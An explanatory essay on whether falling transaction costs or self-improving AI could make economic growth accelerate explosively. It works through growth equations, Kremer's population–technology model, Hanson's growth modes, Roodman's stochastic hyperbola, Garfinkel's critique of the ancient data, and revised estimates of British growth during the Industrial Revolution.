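# Economic singularities: can falling transaction costs and self-improving AI make growth jump?

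## What an economic singularity would be

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point after which an economy's output grows many times faster than before and does not slow back down. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017; final version 2021) defined it as the point at which rapid improvements in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) "cross some boundary", after which the whole economy grows much faster. He set the threshold at 20% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce. Both thresholds are far above the roughly 2% a year at which the developed world has grown since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.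 Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth, in under four years at 20%, and in under three at 30%.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving finite values. People have applied it to human affairs since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential Singularity in the history of the race". Borrowing the term has caused much confusion, because an economy can speed up enormously without any formula going to infinity.

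People who expect such a break mostly rely on one of two arguments. One starts from transaction costs, the costs of using a market: finding partners, learning prices, bargaining, and writing and enforcing contracts. People do much of this work, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents, programs that act for a person or firm, could do it at very low marginal cost. In its strongest form, the argument is that countless worthwhile trades never happen because arranging them would cost more than they would yield. If that cost fell close to zero, all of those trades would become possible at about the same time, firms and markets would reorganise around them, and output would jump.

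The other argument is that AI can do the research that improves AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that if AI speeds up this research, the result is more AI systems, and faster and perhaps more capable ones, which may speed up research again. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Every earlier machine needed people to improve it, and the number of people grows slowly. Machines that improve machines would remove that limit, and progress would compound.

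Even if both arguments are sound, they need not produce the same kind of break.

### Four things "sudden" can mean

Take an economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2% a year, compounding continuously, and change it in four different ways today.

| Change | Output after 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 122 | 201 | 739 |
| A jump in the level: output rises 10% at once, then grows at 2% again | 134 | 222 | 813 |
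| A jump in the growth rate: 3% a year from now on | 135 | 286 | 2,009 |
| A curve that steepens: growth starts at 2% and gains 0.05 percentage points every year | 125 | 274 | 9,002 |
| A formula that reaches infinity: the growth rate rises in proportion to output | 125 | 333 | infinite at year 50 |

Economists call the 10% jump a level effect. The economy is permanently 10% richer than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. The move from 2% to 3% is a growth effect, so the gap keeps widening. After a century, the economy is nearly three times as large as it would have been at 2% growth.

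After ten years, though, both of the accelerating economies are behind the one that got a modest one-off gain, so early figures are a poor guide to which kind of change is under way. The two kinds are even harder to tell apart if the one-off gain arrives slowly, as most technologies do. If the same 10% is spread over a decade, measured growth rises to just under 3% for ten years and then drops back. During that decade, nobody could distinguish it from a growth effect by looking at output alone, without knowing the mechanism.

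Trammell and Korinek (2020) also distinguish two kinds of acceleration in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier and longer version of the survey mentioned above. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They acknowledge that infinite output is physically impossible, but are interested in whether an economy might follow such a path until land, energy or something else limits growth.

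### One formula for slowing, steady and accelerating growth

A single equation covers most of these cases:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+e)

Here y is output, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, k sets the overall speed, and e determines how the gain depends on the size of output. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, k·y^e. If e is zero, the rate stays at k whatever the size of the economy, which is exponential growth. If e is negative, the rate falls as the economy gets bigger. If e is positive, the rate rises as the economy gets bigger, which is hyperbolic growth.

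Start all three at an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year (so k is 0.02):

| Doubling | e = −1 | e = 0 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 50 years | 34.7 years | 25 years |
| From 2 to 4 | 100 years | 34.7 years | 12.5 years |
| From 4 to 8 | 200 years | 34.7 years | 6.3 years |
| From 8 to 16 | 400 years | 34.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Whole climb from 1 to 16 | 750 years | 139 years | 47 years |

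Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. When e is 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. The total never exceeds 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 50, which is what "infinity at a finite date" means.

These are large values of e, chosen to make the pattern visible. With e at 0.1 the first doubling takes 33.5 years, with e at −0.1 it takes 35.9, and economic data are hardly good enough to tell either from the 34.7 years of plain exponential growth. Yet the first economy would reach infinity in 500 years, while the second's growth rate would keep falling. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI presents the same problem, because tiny differences near the borderline decide the outcome and the available measurements are rough and noisy.

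Ord also shows that the equation is less general than it looks. In it, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity, but only because the equation writes growth as a power of y. If the power is replaced with y·log(y), for instance, growth accelerates for ever but output remains finite at every date. Similarly, a process whose monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% need not reach infinity.

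His more practical objection is that an AI system needs time to design and train its successor. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, then only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. On this view, acceleration is quite possible, but a true mathematical singularity is very hard to reach.

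Hardly anyone expects output to actually become infinite. Ord takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that point, when some limit bends the curve into an S-shape, and Genewein and colleagues expect much the same. How far output climbs before the curve bends therefore matters much more than the date at which the formula reaches infinity, which is probably the formula's least useful feature.

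### A curve that looks like a break

When growth is hyperbolic, the date at which it seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. With e at 1, the economy in the table follows y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years since the start. Output is 2 in year 25, 5 in year 40, 10 in year 45 and 50 in year 49. If a chart with ordinary axes ends in year 45, the curve stays in the bottom fifth until year 25, then turns upwards. Most people would place an economic revolution somewhere around that turn. If the chart ends in year 49 instead, the curve stays in the bottom fifth until year 45, so the apparent revolution comes two decades later even though the economy is the same.

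The same economy passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth in year 45, but it still follows the rule it followed in year 1.

One can check for this trap by plotting 1/y instead of y, as Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, recommends. The values in the example fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, and they lie on a perfectly straight line that drops by 0.02 each year. What looked like a slow era and a fast era is one process. A real regime change, a lasting switch from one pattern of growth to another, would show up as a kink in that line. (The trick works as it stands only when e is 1. Other values need a different rescaling.)

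Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did something similar with estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. They look like a hockey stick on ordinary axes but closely follow a straight line on suitably stretched ones. A hockey stick is therefore very weak evidence of a break in history. History may still contain breaks, since growth in the nineteenth century was surprisingly fast even under Roodman's own model.

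### Where growth comes from

So far we have taken the growth of y as given. We need to explain what produces y before we can ask whether cheap agents or self-improving AI could change its path.

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product, or GDP, the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists relate it to its inputs through a production function, a common version of which is

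Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

with Y for output, K for capital (machines, buildings, software), L for labour, and a for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, and the next doubling again by 26%, though it takes twice as many new machines. Piling up capital therefore cannot sustain growth by itself in this version.

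That leaves A, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists find it by subtraction. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point, labour for about 0.7, and the remaining 1.3 points are productivity growth. Better technology and lower transaction costs both add to this remainder, because they let the same people and machines produce more.

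The formula above rests on an assumption about how well machines can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift towards one input when it becomes 1% cheaper relative to another. In Trammell and Korinek's example, left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are on sale. Factory-made and handmade goods replace each other easily, so their elasticity is high.

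To see why this number matters so much, fix labour at 1 and let capital grow, using a production function in which the elasticity, written σ, can vary:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With one unit of each input, output is 1 whatever the elasticity. Now raise capital a hundredfold. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30, and it goes on rising without limit as more capital arrives. If σ is ½, output rises to 1.98. A million times more capital would not get it past 2, because labour has become a bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however abundant the other becomes. (At exactly 1, the case in the earlier formula, output rises to 10.)

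Nordhaus argues that the effect of better computers on growth depends on whether information can replace the labour, energy and materials an economy also needs. If it cannot, better computers eventually stop mattering for growth, however fast they improve. If it can, growth accelerates. In one of his simulations, labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1.25. Growth rises past the top of his chart after about 70 years, without any breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek judge that this elasticity is not currently above one. Whether AI would raise it is an open question.

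### Where ideas come from

Productivity has to come from somewhere too. Ord sets out the standard account, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It is an idea production function, with new ideas as the output and researchers and existing knowledge as the inputs:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is now the number of researchers and δ their basic productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β, above zero, represents diminishing returns to research. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last.

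In the simple case where λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of A is δL/A, so every doubling of knowledge halves the growth rate unless the number of researchers also doubles. Suppose the research workforce grows by 2% a year, which keeps knowledge growing at 2%. A government then doubles the workforce overnight, after which it grows at 2% as before. Knowledge grows at 4% for a while, but the easier ideas run out sooner, and growth sinks back towards 2%. In the end knowledge is twice what it would have been. Even a huge and permanent increase in research effort therefore has only a level effect, meaning that it raises the amount of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate.

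Self-improving AI is a proposed way around this. Suppose the researchers are AI programs, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the power on A in the equation becomes 1 + λ − β. This is the earlier growth equation, with e equal to λ − β. If the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, AI efficiency grows hyperbolically. If they fall short, its growth slows. The outcome depends on λ and β, and nobody knows either precisely. Even if we did, the result would describe AI software, and we would need further steps to draw conclusions about GDP.

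### What it costs to use a market

The argument from transaction costs goes back to Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists in the 1930s described an economy that prices coordinate without anybody directing it. Coase asked why, in that case, firms exist. Inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not in response to prices. Coase called firms "islands of conscious power", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague.

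His answer was that using prices has costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer cannot yet say what work will be needed. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), added the costs of inspecting what one has bought and of settling disputes. On his account, a firm survives only while it coordinates work more cheaply than the market or another firm would. If market costs fall and nothing else changes, some of that work should move out of firms. But the same technology may also make managing people cheaper, so the direction of the shift is not obvious.

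The case for a singularity depends on another point in Coase's lecture. When an exchange would cost more than it would gain, it does not take place, and the extra output from specialisation is lost. Suppose two businesses would gain 50 from working together but would spend 60 on finding each other and agreeing terms. They don't work together, and the loss does not appear in any statistics. If the cost fell to 10, society would be better off by 40. Coase notes that money lowered such costs on a large scale, because under barter a seller has to find someone who both wants the goods and has the right thing to offer in return.

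Transaction costs cannot fall below zero, which limits the direct savings. As an illustration, if an economy used a quarter of its resources to arrange trades and could put all of them into production instead, output would rise from 75 to 100, or by a third. That equals about 14 years of growth at 2%, but the gain would come only once. If it were spread over a decade, annual growth would rise from 2% to about 5% during that decade, well short of Nordhaus's 20%. Trades that nobody makes today would add to the gain, but no one can say in advance by how much.

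Lower transaction costs could do more than this only if they changed the pace at which new ideas appear. They might, because larger markets pay for more research, and specialists who can find each other easily may invent things together that none would have invented alone. But under the idea production function, a one-time increase in research effort that faces the same diminishing returns as before produces another level effect. Growth would feed on itself only if each gain in output paid for enough new research to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

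## World growth since 10,000 BC: a smooth acceleration or a series of jumps

In November 1960 *Science* published the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The more people there were, the faster their number seemed to grow. A short formula that fitted the estimates well gave an infinite population on the date in the title. The world actually has a little over eight billion people. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

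Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew roughly in step with population. If growth has been speeding up smoothly for 12,000 years, explosive growth this century would resume an old trend that has lately stalled. If growth has instead jumped once or twice between fairly steady rates, explosive growth would require another jump, and there are very few past ones to learn from.

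### When population left the curve

The 1960 formula, which *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates, is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles whenever the number of years left until doomsday halves. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this made sense for a species that can communicate. Crowded fruit flies compete for food, but people can cooperate, so larger numbers might make life easier.

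Accounts differ on when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the divergence to the late 1970s, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. A comparison with the population figures that Kremer compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) shows how both can be right.

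| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth over the next decade by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | | |

Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but the population was already larger than the formula predicted and stayed so for about two more decades. Since then the formula's predictions have become far too high. For mid-2023 it gives 54 billion people, while the actual number was 8.06 billion.

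Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman points out in his essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It fell because women in most of the world are having fewer children even as living standards rise, not because of famine or plague. The 1960 formula did not account for this. It described a pattern without explaining it, so it couldn't show when the pattern would end.

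### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer, an economist, supplied an explanation. His model has two parts, one about food and one about ideas.

Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land. The amount of land is fixed, so he sets it to 1:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below one because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which falls as population grows. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. For any state of technology, population then settles at

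p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose landowners receive a third of output (1−α = 1/3), which Kremer considers a generous estimate. A 10% improvement in technology then supports 33% more people at the same income per person.

The other part concerns where the improvements come from. A plough design costs the same to invent whether a hundred people use it or a million, and one farmer's use of it does not stop another's. If everybody has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Writing g for research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

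(dA/dt)/A = g·p

Population follows technology, growing 1/(1−α) times as fast. Putting the two parts together gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth, with e equal to 1 in the general growth equation. The result is nearly the 1960 formula, but the model also explains why growth follows this pattern. The model applies to the world, not to single countries, because ideas cross borders. In Kremer's example, Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it.

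### What Kremer's data can show

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He compared each period's population growth rate with its starting population. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and the best-fitting line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should under the model. Here are some of his figures beside the growth rates that slope would give.

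| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 200 | 190 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
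| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The match is quite good from AD 1000 to 1900 but poor in the ancient world. Around 1000 BC, population was growing about five times as fast as the slope implies, and around 5000 BC more than ten times as fast. These errors barely affect the regression because they are measured in percentage points, and the error in 1000 BC is only about a quarter the size of the error in 1960. A high overall fit is therefore very weak evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the Middle Ages.

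Kremer was aware of the problem. He weighted the periods by their length, repeated the test using only data after 200 BC, and tried three other sets of population estimates, and found a strong relationship each time. He also compared average growth over very long periods, in which short-run disasters matter less. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Growth on these figures accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, but the two increases are also consistent with growth rising in steps.

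Kremer's other test relies on geography. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. If people started with similar technology and population densities everywhere, the larger regions had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. By 1500 they had, with the Old World the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the means of making fire. On Flinders Island, with only about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling into this order would be 1 in 24.

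This is probably the best evidence for the loop, since it does not depend on guesses about growth rates in antiquity. But it is only a ranking of four or five places, and a bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the order better than the sizes of the gaps. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, while the estimate he used was 0.36. Even for that fit, he had to assume that population speeds up growth about six times as strongly as in his own regression.

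### How the loop breaks

The simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. Kremer then drops this assumption, and the explosion goes away.

On his fitted slope, one billion people produce enough new technology to support population growth of about 0.5% a year, four billion enough for 2.1%, and eight billion enough for 4.2%. World population has never grown much faster than 2.1% a year, so at some point technology can support faster growth than births provide, and the extra output makes people richer instead of more numerous. While people are poor, higher income leads to more surviving children. As they get richer, it starts to lead to fewer, because an hour spent on childcare costs more in lost wages and parents spend more on each child's education. After this change, called the demographic transition, new ideas still raise output, but the extra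 output no longer increases the number of people who can come up with ideas.

A single set of equations can produce what looks like a break in growth. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) studies a growth model in which living standards hardly change for thousands of years, even as technology and population grow, and then rise dramatically.

Growth after the transition depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If they do not, a constant population can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If they do, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the population's, so when population stops growing, technology's growth rate gradually falls towards zero unless something other than people, such as AI, supplies the ideas. Kremer's rough estimates suggest that ideas do get harder to find, so the feedback loop between population and technology that may have accelerated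 growth in the past would now lead to a slowdown.

### Three eras of steady growth

Many historians describe the past as a few long eras separated by revolutions. The economist Robin Hanson formalized this view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models world output since two million BC as a combination of three "modes", each growing at its own constant rate.

| Mode | Time to double | Date it became the largest part of the economy |
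|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

A new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Suppose it makes up a thousandth of output and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900. For the first century, its growth hardly shows in the total. After 150 years it has doubled ten times and is about as large as the rest of the economy, and after that the whole economy grows at nearly its pace. The sector's own growth rate stays the same throughout. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology.

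His model also has a setting for how abruptly one mode replaces another. The fit gives a sharp switch from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and workers, and a much more gradual one from farming to industry. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson later estimated that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. Each took much less time than the economy before it had needed to double.

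Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But it also had more adjustable numbers, and its details are shaky. Its 6.3-year doubling time for industry is much shorter than any the world economy has achieved. Hanson argued that the switch to industry was still under way and that growth would continue to rise. His formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the crossover in 2020, but by Roodman's figures, output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Another version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, has a final doubling time of 15 years and has been more accurate. Using only data up to 1900, it would have predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise.

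### What two switches can tell us about a third

Hanson estimated that if a fourth mode sped up growth by as much as earlier switches had, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His estimates varied. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had estimated a doubling time between one month and four years, and in IEEE Spectrum he gave a week to a month. The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting had, his preferred model put the next switch in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with an era in which animal brains grew, which was not economic growth, gave 2072. Using only hunting and farming but counting doublings differently gave 2067 or 2075. A different model in his essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) put fast growth about a century and a half away.

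Two past jumps are too few to narrow down the size of a third. Hanson estimates that growth sped up about 250 times with farming and about 60 times with industry. If we treat these as two random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the next draw has even odds of falling between about 36 and 420 times, which would cut today's 15-year doubling time to somewhere between five months and two weeks. A range with 95% odds would run from growth 50,000 times slower to growth 800 million times faster. This also assumes that a third jump will happen, which the first two do not establish.

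Hanson's wording is more careful than his headline numbers. In an abstract of the same paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, which seems about right. The record shows that growth rates can rise by a large factor and stay high, so we shouldn't treat 3% as fixed, but we can't use it to predict the size or date of the next rise.

### Adding chance to the curve

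Roodman returned to a single smooth curve, but one that allows for plagues and wars. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), presents the result as an "outside view", a forecast based on past changes that ignores today's circumstances. He contrasted it with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

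In Roodman's equation, the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a power B. This power corresponds to e in the general growth equation, so any value above zero means that growth accelerates towards infinity. Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling of population doubles the population growth rate.

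The model also adds a random shock at every moment, and the effects of each shock persist. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so everything afterwards happens later. For an economy starting in 10,000 BC, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 1527. Roodman plotted 20 simulated histories, of which one exploded by 3000 BC and some had still not exploded by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that no explosion ever happens.

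That last figure is a real-world probability only if the equation is right. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity avoidable, but it didn't. He also tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to each date and simulating output at the next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with actual output at a low percentile four times in a row. If the model were correct, these percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100.

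By a rough calculation that leaves out the random shocks, an economy with B at 0.55 that explodes in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. That is nearly double the actual average since 2000.

Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that the model is not flexible enough to accommodate the break. He takes the model's infinity as a sign of instability. A system that grows faster as it gets bigger might take off, or it might pass some environmental limit and collapse. That lesson is reasonable, but it is far from a forecast that output will become infinite in 2047.

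### Where the ancient numbers come from

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman mostly share one source, so they don't offer three independent views of the long run. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In 1998, the economic historian Brad DeLong used Kremer's population series to estimate world output, inferring early incomes from how fast population was growing. Hanson used DeLong's output series with different figures for prehistory. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, each living on $400 a year, an assumed subsistence income. For most of the record, then, output is population multiplied by a guessed income that hardly changes.

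McEvedy and Jones were frank about their early figures. "We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined newer archaeological data, including estimates that use the number of radiocarbon-datable remains as a proxy for the number of people. Most of these series did not clearly show hyperbolic growth before modern times, and the best-founded ones were weakly in tension with it. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

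An error in a single population estimate could erase the acceleration in ancient growth. By Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead slowed slightly, from 0.042% a year to 0.034%.

### The case for a smooth curve without the bad data

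In reply, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and thought the estimate for AD 1 could plausibly be off by a factor of two or more. But he argued that without reliable data we should fall back on what we found plausible beforehand, and that a smooth, noisy acceleration is the simpler hypothesis. A model with three eras has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He suggested that people take it seriously largely because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events, and that this sense rests on the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel rejects. Growth has also clearly accelerated since 1500, a period for which the data are decent.

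The point about extra parameters is sound and counts against Hanson's impressive fit. The point about the period since 1500 is weaker, because Garfinkel's alternative, a transition spread over several centuries, would also produce centuries of rising growth. The two readings differ on whether growth was already accelerating long before 1500, and we cannot determine this from the data.

Christiano accepts that a jump makes sense in one case. If total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, and only the amount they grow keeps increasing, growth will pick up quite suddenly once farming becomes a large share of the total. Hanson's modes work in much the same way. But for the past 10,000 years, Christiano thinks there are too many possible explanations for each break for any one to be compelling.

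Roodman replied in the same forum discussion that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Growth could still accelerate even if Kremer's version, in which growth is strictly proportional to size, were false. A singularity requires only that B be above zero. He also objected that people on all sides judged curves by eye, without saying how large or how random the errors should be, so nothing could count as a bad fit. He found it quite plausible that growth has accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them. But he doubted that episodic growth would make the future less extreme. If every new mode arrives sooner than the last and grows a hundred times faster, Hanson's series of jumps also reaches infinity. That conclusion requires an endless supply of new modes, however, and we have seen two switches so far.

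Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to the hyperbola was messier than three clean exponentials. In his account, growth in each era followed no simple pattern but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose when the era changed. This is plausible but hard to test. If it is right, fitting curves to long-run data is fairly useless for forecasting, because forecasters mainly need to know what sets the ceiling now.

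This exchange undermines most of the quantitative case. Davidson's more modest argument from ignorance is that growth has sped up a great deal over history, we do not fully understand why, and so we should give some probability to its happening again. This argument depends only on the contrast between ancient and modern growth, which is far too large for any plausible error in the population figures to explain.

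### A kink around 1700

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population record in 2025 with data up to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time and looked for kinks in the line.

He found neither a single hyperbola nor a set of flat steps. From 10,000 BC to about 3000 BC his population curve is nearly exponential, roughly tripling every 3,000 years. It then bends upwards, following

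dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

with T and C constant. While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is close to exponential. As population gets larger, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Left alone, this curve would have reached infinity in the year 3130, and it would have given a population of only about 0.8 billion today. Around 1693, however, the data leave it for a much steeper curve of the same form, which heads for infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. On this reading both camps are partly right, because growth was accelerating slowly for millennia and then jumped to a faster acceleration.

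The size of the jump is less certain than the graph suggests. Yakovenko says that the number of people added per year quadrupled around 1693, but he is comparing two fitted curves at the point where they cross. In Kremer's older figures, population growth rose much less than fourfold, from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.39% in the eighteenth. Population hardly grew in the early seventeenth century, when war devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China. Yakovenko relies on another compilation of historical estimates for the earlier millennia, so Garfinkel's doubts also apply to the gentle early bend in Yakovenko's graph.

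Since 2000 the data have stopped fitting the steeper curve too. Yakovenko replaces the infinity in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall mirrors the rise because he chose a symmetrical function, and nothing in the data since 2000 requires it. The peak already looks too low. In 2023 the world had 8.06 billion people and was adding about 70 million a year. At that pace, population would have passed his peak by about the end of 2025.

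## England's Industrial Revolution and East Asia's catch-up

World population figures are too rough to show how abrupt the change around 1700 was, but England has much better records. Manor accounts list crops and livestock from the 1270s, records of builders' wages go back just as far, and church registers allow good population estimates from about 1540. Historians have used these records to study the Industrial Revolution, the spread of machines, factories and coal power through Britain from about 1760. It has seemed more gradual as they have studied it more closely.

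### A smaller take-off

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow compared the start of modern growth to an aircraft's take-off, a decisive break lasting two or three decades. Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British output that seemed to support this view, and in 1981 Charles Feinstein used them to estimate productivity growth. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then lowered the estimates of output growth, and Crafts lowered them again for the early nineteenth century in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019).

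| Annual growth | Feinstein, 1981 | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | Crafts, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Output, 1801–1830 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Output, 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Productivity, 1760–1800 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Productivity, 1801–1830 | 1.3% | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Productivity, 1831–1860 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

(In the 2019 column, the first period averages two shorter ones and the last ends in 1856.)

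The newest estimates show output rising by 62% in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, down from 122% in the old ones. They also remove the jump in productivity growth in 1801 and the fall that followed. Productivity growth now stays near 0.2% a year until 1830 and reaches 1.3% only between 1856 and 1873, a century after the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution.
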